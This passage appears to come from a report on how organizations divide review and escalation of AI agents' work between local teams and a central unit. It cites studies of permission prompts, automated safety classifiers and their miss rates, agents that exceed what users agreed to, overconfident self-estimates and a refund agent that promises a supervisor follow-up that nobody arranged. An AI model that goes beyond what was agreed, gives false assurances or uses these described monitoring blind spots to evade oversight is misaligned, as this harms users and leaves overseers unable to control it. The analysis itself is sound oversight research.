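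Local teams also need the fault log for their own work. Mumford reports that at Volvo's Kalmar plant, where each group of workers assembled a whole car, self-managing groups separated by space and time found it harder to coordinate than groups in a conventional hierarchy. They needed excellent information systems to make up for it. A fault log that only head office can read would not help local teams, and would break Cherns's principle of information flow.

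A shared log can still change who decides, even if nobody intends it to. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) studied American and European manufacturers. They start from a trade-off between giving people lower down the knowledge to solve a problem themselves and having them ask someone above. Easier access to information should push decisions down because people can solve more problems themselves, while easier communication should push decisions up because people can ask for help more readily.

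The data were consistent with this. Plant managers had more autonomy where firms used software that gathers company data in one system, and workers had more where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both had less where firms had internal networks that made communication easier. The results became stronger when the researchers tried to separate cause from correlation, for example by using each firm's distance from the German town where the leading maker of the data software began, since nearby firms were more likely to have adopted it. Still, the data came from factories before 2013. A fault log for AI agents could also both gather information in one place and make communication easier.

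A team that can search the log, find that eleven others had the same problem and copy their solution has less reason to ask head office. But the team will gradually stop deciding if head office reads the entries each morning and sends back instructions, so the retailer should write down what the log's keeper may do with an entry.

### What the central unit keeps

A central unit in the invented retailer would keep permissions, model changes, common minimum rules and the log.

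The organization sets the outer limits on what agents may access and do. If one team lets its agent change the shared customer database, the other 39 teams bear the consequences, most of which the first team can't observe. A team may set tighter limits for its own agent, such as a lower spending cap, because it then bears most of the inconvenience itself. Passi and Singh also want organizations to specify who can halt an agent or revoke its credentials (the passwords and keys that let it into other systems).

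The central unit should control model changes because all the teams use the same model. A new version might read letters better but handle gift cards worse, and a team that sells no gift cards would never find out. Before the change, the central unit can test the new version on difficult cases from every team. It is also better placed to negotiate with the supplier. Passi and Singh advise organizations to adopt an agent only if they get access to logs after an incident and the right to an independent assessment. A single customer-service team probably couldn't get the supplier to agree to either.

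The common rules should be few, as Cherns's principle of minimal critical specification requires. One such rule might require every team to describe faults in the log in the same terms, so that the faults can be counted. Detailed instructions for the agent itself also have drawbacks. The biology team debated how much of the method to put into an agent's instructions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones made it generate more text and so cost more to run. The team also didn't expect other scientists to spell out every step. If head office writes detailed instructions for all 40 teams, they will probably be wrong for some products, and each error will become a shared fault.

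The central unit is a less suitable place for the log, because people may not report faults to a department that can take their agent away. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, faced the same problem with safety reports. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes the FAA's explanation that its role as an enforcer would discourage people from trusting the safety reporting system. The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the system, and FAA rules generally prohibit using the reports for enforcement. A large company could likewise give the log to a group that has no say over permissions or bonuses. A smaller company, with perhaps only three people in its central unit, would have to promise instead that nobody will use an honest report against the person who made it.

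## Place review: what is checked, when and by whom

Giving a control to the local team doesn't settle what the team should look at. At the invented retailer, no reviewer can read all 500 of a day's refunds properly. The reviewer could read fewer of them, step in at a different point in the work, or let software look first. Organizations mostly choose among five arrangements, and can combine them:

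| What people check | When | Who is well placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Before it takes effect | The person using the agent, if there are only a few actions |
| The plan | Before the agent starts | The person who set the task |
| The finished work | Before anyone relies on it | Someone in the local team who could have done the work |
| A sample | Usually afterwards | Someone who didn't do the first review, with a central unit choosing the cases |
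| Whatever an automated check refers | Before it takes effect | The local team, while a central unit runs the check |

Nearly all the evidence comes from software development, where agents are in heavy use and the tools record who approved what.

### Approving every action

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But many users want to avoid the prompts. About half of those who run the tool from a command line have written rules that allow some commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions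 start with the permission checks off.

Anthropic also tested how often people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

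Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures to explain why the automated check was becoming the default. There is no particular reason to doubt the counts, but the company chose what to compare. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 percent figures come from different people. Those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

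The 13.6 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what a finance clerk would catch, but the test does show that a person can approve many requests in a row without reviewing them much. A workplace is most like the test when prompts are frequent, real faults are rare and the reviewer has little stake in the result. A clerk who approves 500 refunds a day is in roughly that position, unlike a manager who approves three large payments a week from her own budget.

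Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose between manual approval and the automated check themselves. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), also published by Anthropic, describes a customer who goes back to checking each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, the manual sessions included more work where serious damage was possible. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

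### Letting software pass the routine actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automated check. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without being checked. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later. For everything else, an AI classifier decides whether to allow or block the action. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

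In Anthropic's own tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Those 52 cases include only faults that somebody noticed, either an employee who refused the action or someone who flagged it later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

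Suppose a check on refunds did equally well, and a team handled 500 cases a day, ten of them wrong. The check would refer about eight of the wrong cases and two of the others to a reviewer, who could spend half an hour on each. About two wrong refunds would go out unreviewed. A real refund check would probably do worse, because an unjustified refund doesn't look dangerous the way a command to delete a database does.

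A central unit should run the check, since it can test it on every team's cases and keep it up to date. The teams should have a say in which actions the check refers to a person, and Anthropic's design allows for this. The rules for interpreting an action are the same for everyone, but each customer can define which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. Vorwerck describes a platform manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who made one adjustment, so that the check never approves messages to other people. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro had earlier built his own version, which passed the routine 90 percent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. He still reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code by hand before they go out. Anthropic selected these customer stories, but they suggest a sensible default of referring actions that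 affect people outside the team.

### Approving the plan

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it is in ordinary language and describes the whole task. Rejecting it early also saves work. The high rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show what share of bad plans they catch. They may reject a sound plan because they have thought of something better, and nobody has counted the bad plans they approved.

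Developers themselves treat planning as part of oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight work:

- *A priori control*: before giving the agent a task, developers set limits and write standing instructions.
- *Co-planning*: they work out the approach with the agent and break the task into small pieces.
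- *Real-time monitoring*: they watch the agent work and step in if necessary.
- *Post hoc review*: they check and correct the result.

The first two happen before the agent starts. Developers put effort into them partly so they would have less to review and repair later. If the agent still didn't understand, one developer would write the crucial lines of code himself and let the agent do the rest.

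The drawback is that developers then tend to treat the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." A developer with that attitude would have missed the single-fly shortcut in Passi and Singh's laboratory study, since a plan to compare average speeds would have looked fine. Software can do some of the checking, such as flagging tools the agent used that weren't in the plan, but someone who knows the work still has to look at the method.

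The person who set the task is the best judge of a plan because they know its purpose. A central reviewer can see that a plan would touch a forbidden database, but not that it answers the wrong question. The refund agent doesn't produce a plan worth approving for each case. The closest equivalent is its instructions, which shape thousands of decisions. If a reviewer and someone from finance spend an hour checking the instructions' new paragraph about late delivery before it goes live, they may well prevent more wrong refunds than they would by reading cases for a week.

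### Inspecting the finished work

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked most about reviewing agents' work afterward and rarely monitored agents in real time. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agents finished them quickly. Agents now often work for hours, so some real-time monitoring, or at least a pause halfway through, may have become more useful.

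Reviewing an agent's finished code is slow because the developer didn't write it and has to work out how it fits together. If the developer asks for a correction, the agent may change other parts as well, so the developer has to read all of it again. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. Others let the agent work unchecked on prototypes that nobody depended on.

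Most developers had other shortcuts besides trusting the plan. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar. The last of these is the most worrying, because developers then did the least checking on the work they understood least. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

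Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for tests, which can be more reliable than a tired reader if somebody other than the agent decided what they should cover. But the interviews don't show how many faults the shortcuts let through. The study also covered only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

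A much larger study shows more clearly what happens to review when output doubles. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can check before they enter the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. By April 2026 each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

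| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra work was either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person at all, though some of the silent approvals surely followed a careful reading.

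The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that the measure misses defects nobody has reversed, service incidents, and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The study can't show whether much of the earlier human review was unnecessary or the damage hadn't surfaced yet. It also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

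He and colleagues advise organizations to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Otherwise reviewers will decide case by case and in a hurry which changes to let through unreviewed. The remaining reviews should go to people in the local team who could have done the work themselves, provided they still do enough of it to keep the skill.

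### Inspecting a sample

Checking a sample is a poor way to stop individual faults. If the retailer's reviewer reads 25 of the team's 500 refunds, chosen at random, the sample will contain a wrong one only about every other day. The other nine or ten wrong refunds a day still go out. But if 40 teams each read 25 cases, their combined sample is 1,000 cases a day, with about 20 wrong refunds in it. Within a week, someone who sees all the wrong refunds found has about 100 to compare, and can tell whether a particular product or instruction is causing many of them. Sampling won't help much with the rare model error from the earlier example, which affects one case in 20,000, because a sample of one case in 20 would include it only about once in 20 working days.

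Anthropic has people check a sample of the changes its automated code reviewers approve. Its AI model Claude now produces about 80 percent of the code it merges, according to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Clinton, the company's deputy security chief. The company sorts its code by risk and keeps strict human approval for some of it. Automated reviewers can approve other changes, and the sample that people check is weighted towards the riskier ones. A new automated reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which it only posts comments for a person to approve, until the company has some trust in it.

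Weighting the sample towards risk makes sense, because reviewers then spend their time where a miss would do the most harm. Part of the sample should still be purely random, since the people who set the weights may be wrong about where the risk lies.

A central unit should draw the sample so that teams cannot choose the cases that make them look best. That unit may not know enough to judge the cases, so the retailer could have each team review another team's sample. A reviewer who handles garden furniture knows enough about refunds to judge a case about lamps and has no reason to protect the lamp team's figures.

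### Sign-off by somebody more senior

After a bad failure, managers often want a more experienced person to approve changes. Amazon appeared to do this in March 2026, although the company denies it. Its shopping site had gone down for nearly six hours that month, and customers couldn't complete purchases. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In the same note, according to the newspaper, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change.

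Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements are false, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, the outdated-wiki failure, an engineer followed the tool's inaccurate advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites other news reports that somebody deleted the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting, and that Treadwell wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Wharton's commentary treats the extra senior reviews as fact. The note may have described an intention that never became a rule, but outsiders can't tell. Nobody has published results from such a rule at Amazon, so the case can't show whether senior sign-off works.

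The incident shows how easily sign-off can miss the changes it is meant to catch. If Amazon's account is right, a senior engineer who knew that part of the system might have recognized that the AI tool's advice was outdated. But an engineer who reads the advice and then makes the change by hand may not think of it as "AI-assisted", and so may never ask for sign-off. Amazon also says that its systems let one user error spread further than it should have. A technical limit on how far a single change can reach would have contained the error, regardless of who approved the change.

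A more distant senior reviewer has probably seen similar changes fail before, knows which other systems depend on this one, and doesn't share the junior engineer's deadline. The senior can also refuse a change more easily than a close colleague can. But the senior knows less about the particular task, and everyone else has to wait for the review. The junior engineer may also check less carefully because someone more senior will look at the change later.

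The biggest drawback of senior sign-off may be the time it takes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, an active developer produced about 44 pull requests a month by April 2026. A senior who signed off everything from six such developers would have 264 a month, or nearly 13 every working day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take more than three hours a day. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* notes that such a rule moves experienced engineers from building to reviewing. Many would probably approve changes without reading them properly, much as the testers did after 50 prompts.

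The "controlled friction" that Treadwell reportedly proposed is more practical because it bases review on what a change could damage. Wharton likewise recommends senior review where AI-assisted changes affect revenue, legal compliance or customers. If one change in 20 touches payments or the checkout, the same senior has about three a week to review and can read them properly. Reviewing every such change, with or without AI, would be simpler still, since a bad change to the checkout does the same damage either way.

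### When a second reviewer helps

Senior sign-off usually follows a review by a colleague. An organization that doesn't fully trust either the local team or the central unit may also be tempted to have both review the work. A second review helps more when the two reviewers miss different faults.

Take the retailer's letters again, with ten misread letters a day in each team. The local reviewer catches 80 percent of them and the reviewer at head office 50 percent. If their misses are unrelated, the local reviewer leaves two misread letters and head office catches one of those. Together they catch nine of the ten:

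Combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9

The 90 percent figure assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. If some letters are easy to catch, the five that head office would catch may all be among the eight that the local reviewer has already caught, and the combined rate would stay at 80 percent. If the head-office reviewer is good at the letters that the local reviewer finds hard, the two could catch all ten.

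Even at 90 percent, the second review may not be worth its cost. It catches one more misread letter a day, which saves 40 euros, but a head-office reviewer shared between two teams costs each team 125 euros a day. The second review pays for itself only if a missed letter costs more than 125 euros, so the retailer might reserve double review for letters that threaten legal action.

The benefit shrinks further if the reviewers rely on each other. Suppose the head-office reviewer sees that a colleague has already passed a letter, and so reads only one in five properly. Head office then catches 10 percent of what the local reviewer missed, rather than 50, and the combined rate falls to 82 percent. If the local reviewer also relaxes, knowing that head office will look again, and drops from 80 to 70 percent, the two together catch only 73 percent, which is less than the 80 percent a careful local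 reviewer would catch alone.

Anthropic's test provides rare real data on how often people and an automated check miss the same dangerous commands. The check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked six that the check allowed. Adding human review to the check would therefore have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the misses had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, rather than only six. The people and the software judged the commands separately, so deference can't explain the overlap. Some dangerous commands were probably hard for both to recognize. People caught so few commands in this test that they couldn't have added much even without the overlap, and a careful expert with fewer prompts might have added more.

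A second reviewer's value also depends on which cases they see. A reviewer who looks at what the first one passed can catch more faults. One who looks only at what the first one flagged can remove false alarms, but can't catch what the first one missed and may mistakenly clear some real faults. In Anthropic's two-stage automated check, the second stage reviews only what the first flags. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the cases in which an agent had gone too far. With the second stage, false alarms fell to 0.4 percent but misses rose to 17 percent. A company that sends its automated alarms to a person for confirmation accepts the same trade-off, and shouldn't count that person as an extra safeguard against missed faults.

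Reviewers are less likely to miss the same faults if they look at different things. The local reviewer can compare the letter with what the team knows about the customer, while head office compares the agent's reading with thousands of similar letters. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second also helps, as does withholding the agent's explanation. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input so that they can't lead it to a bad decision.

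Clinton describes several automated code reviewers that each look for one narrow kind of problem, and says they therefore don't share blind spots. Narrow tasks and different background information probably do reduce the overlap. But reviewers that run on the same model may still share its blind spots, and adding more of them will do little about that. A person who knows what the code is for, or a test that runs it, is more likely to find what they missed.

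## Place escalation: who receives the hard cases

Some refunds need a decision that neither the agent nor the reviewer working alongside it can make, such as when a customer returns four of six chairs and encloses a letter from her lawyer. Something then has to trigger a transfer to someone who can decide.

### What sets off an escalation

| Trigger | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Every refund above 200 euros goes to a person | Small wrong refunds pass, and large correct ones take up a person's time |
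| The agent's own doubt | The agent asks if the policy covers late delivery | The agent misses the gap, or asks about something it could look up |
| Automated monitor | Software flags a chat with an angry customer | The flag comes too late, or false alarms swamp the receiver |
| A person | A clerk takes over a chat that is going badly | Nobody is watching, or the clerk hesitates to bother someone senior |

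A fixed rule is the easiest trigger to test. In an example from *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, purchasing software holds any order of 50,000 euros or more for up to 600 seconds and cancels it unless a manager approves it in that time. The rule depends only on the amount, so the software never misjudges whether it applies, but an absurd order for 49,000 euros would still go through. Such a rule belongs in the software that places the order, because an agent can misread or ignore a rule that exists only in its written instructions.

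Automated monitors can notice more, but because most cases are fine, even a low rate of false alarms can send the receiver many correct cases. Suppose a team handles 500 refunds a day and 10 are wrong. A monitor that catches eight of the wrong refunds and flags 5 percent of the correct ones sends the receiver about 25 correct refunds along with the eight wrong ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends taking into account how many cases people can review when setting a monitor's sensitivity.

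### How well agents recognize when to ask

The other triggers would matter much less if agents reliably knew when to ask, but studies from 2026 suggest that agents are still poor at this. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled several pieces of necessary information in each of 300 coding and database tasks. Agents could question a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about these gaps. Four leading models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when given complete information, but only 5 to 39 percent when they had to ask for what was missing.

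These pass rates make the agents look worse than they are, because an agent had to find every gap to pass. An agent that finds each gap 60 percent of the time will find all four in a task only 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). The share of gaps found is more informative. On the database tasks it ranged from 14 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex to 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and on the software tasks the best model found 36 percent. Between 44 and 74 percent of the agents' questions, depending on the model and the kind of task, had nothing to do with any gap.

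Someone has to be available to answer the agent's questions throughout the work, not only at the start, because most gaps become visible only during the work. When Claude had to ask its questions without looking at the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61 to 11 percent.

Newer models still ask too few questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often left out part of what they wanted. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 percent, and the other models in 5 percent or less. Of the questions asked by all models, 24 percent were about something the user had left out and 53 percent were about something the user had already stated. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a similar test on mobile phones, agents with a separate step for asking questions found more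 of the missing information and completed more tasks, but also asked more unnecessary questions.

All these tests used simulated people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in real use, Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic concedes that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

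An organization could instead have the agent estimate its chance of success and escalate when the estimate is low. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second copy of each model judge the finished work on 100 coding tasks and estimate the chance that it was successful. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77 percent, while the true success rate was 22 percent. The other two models also greatly overestimated their success.

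The estimates also barely separated good work from bad. Given one success and one failure, they ranked the success higher only 51 to 58 percent of the time, and guessing would achieve 50. Escalating at a higher figure could compensate for overconfidence, but no threshold can make up for estimates that rank work this poorly. In simulated customer service, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that several measures of an agent's uncertainty often predicted failure little better than chance. For now, an agent's uncertainty estimate is useful as an extra trigger for escalation, but a retailer shouldn't rely on it to catch expensive mistakes.

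### What happened when people took over from an agent

The best field evidence on triggers comes from Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's main shopping site. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report an experiment there with 647 customer-service workers in August 2024. About half, chosen at random, supervised an agent that handled standard enquiries, and dealt with all their other chats themselves. Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker if the problem was beyond the agent or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also take over earlier on their own initiative. The researchers compared each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start:

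| How the chat reached a person | Chats | Customer rating (out of 5) | Customers who came back with the same issue within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor found a problem beyond the agent | 4,879 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Monitor found a frustrated customer | 954 | Down 0.93 | Up 6 points |
| Worker took over unprompted | 1,362 | Down 0.52 | Down 3 points, possibly by chance |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | Down 0.86 | No clear change |

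Wang and colleagues think timing explains much of this. The monitor tended to detect frustration late in the chat, when little could be done to help. Workers then seemed to give up. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and offered fewer solutions.

That is plausible, but the experiment assigned workers at random, not escalations. The monitor picked out chats because the customer was unhappy, while customers in the matched chats may have been content, so part of the gap would probably have appeared no matter who took over or when. Ratings also fell almost as much when nobody intervened, so many customers may have disliked talking to the agent. The result for technical problems is more encouraging, since people could rescue those cases without visible loss of quality, although the chats took longer.

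The workers who received these cases still served customers themselves, much as a local team would. Ratings of the chats they handled without the agent rose slightly, by 0.09 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that specialists who only supervised might step in sooner, but would lose touch with ordinary problems and spend their days with angry customers. The experiment had no such specialists, so it could not test this comparison.

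### Four queues or one

A local receiver knows the products and can often settle a case quickly, but may be away when it arrives. A central queue has several people who share the cases. Suppose four refund teams each send eight cases an hour to their own reviewer, who can handle ten an hour at six minutes each.

The standard queueing formulas assume that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few take very long. People take cases in order of arrival. For one reviewer, with λ cases arriving per hour and the capacity to handle μ per hour, the average wait before anyone starts on a case is:

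Wait = λ / [μ × (μ − λ)] = 8 / [10 × (10 − 8)] = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes

If the same four people share one queue, 32 cases an hour arrive and the group can handle 40. Here P is the probability that all four are busy when a case arrives, which the standard Erlang C formula puts at about 0.6:

Wait = P / (4μ − λ) = 0.596 / (40 − 32) = 0.075 hours, or about 4.5 minutes

The shared queue is so much faster because nobody sits idle while a colleague has five cases waiting. But people who don't know the team's products or customers may need longer per case, and even one extra minute removes nearly all of the advantage:

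| Arrangement | Minutes per case | Average wait | Cases that wait over half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate queues | 6 | 24 minutes | 29% |
| Two queues, each shared by two teams | 6 | 11 minutes | 10% |
| One shared queue | 6 | 4.5 minutes | 1% |
| One shared queue, less local knowledge | 7 | 22 minutes | 27% |
| One shared queue, still less local knowledge | 7.5 | Grows without limit | – |

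At 7.5 minutes per case, the four people can handle exactly 32 cases an hour, as many as arrive. That leaves them no spare time to clear the backlog from a busy spell, so in the long run the queue keeps growing.

A shared queue also helps when a reviewer is ill. The remaining three can handle 30 six-minute cases an hour, so the shared queue would grow by about two cases an hour. With separate queues, the absent reviewer's queue would grow by eight an hour, and the other three would be unaffected.

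The formulas use the same working speed for every arrangement, which may be wrong. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* studied an emergency department and found that patients' stays were 17 percent shorter, and their waits 9 percent shorter, when each doctor had a separate queue. According to the University of Pennsylvania, the department was in a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California and had switched from a pooled queue. Doctors with their own queues probably had more reason to keep patients moving, because nobody else would take the next one. This was a single department, and treating a patient is very different from deciding a refund, but the finding is a reason not to rely on the 4.5-minute figure.

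Pairing teams that sell similar goods looks like the best starting point for the retailer. It cuts the average wait from 24 minutes to 11, and the two reviewers could probably judge each other's cases about as quickly as their own. Questions about the agent's behaviour should still go to the central unit.

### Sepsis Watch, where nurses watched centrally and doctors decided

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina combined central monitoring with local decisions years before today's AI agents. Its emergency department began using a system called Sepsis Watch in November 2018. The system predicted which patients would develop sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that is hard to diagnose early, but took no action itself.

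Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch* describes how nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched the scores of the department's patients in an app. If a patient was at high risk or already met the criteria for sepsis, a nurse contacted the patient's doctor. If the doctor diagnosed sepsis, the nurse tracked whether the patient got the recommended care within three and six hours. There were few enough cases for the nurses to telephone the doctors. In the six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria and seven were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a later review.

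The nurses' calls to doctors took far more work than the workflow suggests. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) calls this "repair work", because the new system had disrupted the usual relations between staff and the nurses had to mend them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary notes that a nurse who called a doctor about a possible diagnosis was reversing the normal hierarchy. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses used what they knew about the team's schedules to choose a good moment, and they had to find tactful ways to tell a doctor about a risk score. The hospital hadn't planned for this work, which was easy to overlook.

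Nobody could see why Duke's system had flagged a patient. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that the nurses gathered more information "to arm ourselves for that phone call." Staff also invented explanations. One nurse believed the system searched the records for keywords, which it didn't, and one doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Duke changed its training and documentation after hearing about this.

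Later evaluations leave the medical benefit uncertain. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says that the hospital has doubled the rate at which patients receive the full three-hour set of tests and treatments. That rate doesn't measure how patients fared, and the nurses' reminders may have contributed as much to the increase as the predictions. The 2025 review still described Sepsis Watch as under evaluation. It also mentions a test of the model's predictions on data from four emergency departments elsewhere, but that test did not cover the telephone calls.

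A different system at the University of California San Diego has better evidence on survival. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), a before-and-after study in two emergency departments, linked the system's introduction to a fall of 1.9 percentage points in hospital deaths from sepsis. It describes this as the first such finding for a deep-learning model, so its researchers evidently knew of no comparable result from Duke. Nurses reported telling a doctor in only about 55 percent of cases, and patients in those cases got antibiotics sooner. An alert may achieve very little if the first person to see it doesn't pass it on. But no known study has compared Duke's central nurses with alerts that go straight to the treating doctor.

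### Who sets the threshold

Somebody has to decide how doubtful a case must be before it goes to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule. If the agent acts, the expected loss is its chance of being wrong multiplied by the cost of an error. If it escalates, the loss is the cost of the receiver's time. It should therefore escalate when its chance of being right falls below:

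Threshold = 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

If six minutes of a reviewer's time cost 4 euros and a wrong refund costs 40, the agent should escalate a case when its estimated chance of being right is below 90 percent. If a wrong refund costs only 8 euros, that threshold falls to 50 percent. The rule assumes that the agent's estimate is accurate and that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer gets 5 percent of cases wrong, the 90 percent threshold falls to 85, because escalating no longer removes all the risk.

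Escalation also works less well when many other cases are waiting. The average wait for the single reviewer is 14 minutes at seven cases an hour, 24 minutes at eight and 54 minutes at nine. Tired reviewers may also begin to approve everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect and finds that the safest policy does not escalate every case, because extra cases make the reviewer worse at judging all of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. If the queue exceeds that limit, the organization should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

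Panigrahi (2026) argues in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* that operations managers should own these thresholds, with IT and the supplier only helping to implement them. Panigrahi is an executive at a company that sells software to manufacturers, and he doesn't test the idea. But he is probably right that the people running a process know best what an error costs there. A supplier wouldn't know, for example, that a wrong refund on a sofa costs fifty times as much as one on a cushion.

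A team with its own reviewer can set its own threshold for escalation, because it bears the delays itself. In a shared queue, one cautious team could delay everyone else's cases, so the teams need to agree on a limit for how many cases each may send. The central unit should set a minimum requirement for escalating cases that could harm the whole company, such as suspected fraud.

The retailer should also check the thresholds whenever it changes the model. On the same vaguely described office tasks, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A new model could therefore double the queue or empty it even if customers' problems stayed the same. *SARC* recommends that each threshold have a named owner, an approval record, a starting date and a history of changes. With that information,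 the retailer could at least find out why the queue suddenly grew.

### What the receiver needs and may decide

Each escalation also needs someone to receive it. In a simulated refund case in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the agent had to refer the customer to a supervisor but apparently had no information on who that was, so it asked the customer for the supervisor's email address. When the customer pointed out the mistake, the agent apologized and promised that a supervisor would be in touch within one business day. Nobody had arranged this, so a real customer would have been left waiting.

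For a refund, the receiver should get:

- the customer's original message and the relevant order data, as well as the agent's summary
- the action the agent proposes, and anything it has already done
- the reason for the escalation, such as the rule that applied or the question the agent couldn't answer
- the deadline, and what will happen if nobody replies in time

A case with missing information comes back to the reviewer later. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows how these returns can lengthen waits even when new cases arrive no faster. If one in ten of the cases a reviewer handles rejoins the queue, the reviewer in the earlier example faces 8.9 cases an hour instead of eight, and the average wait doubles from 24 minutes to 48.

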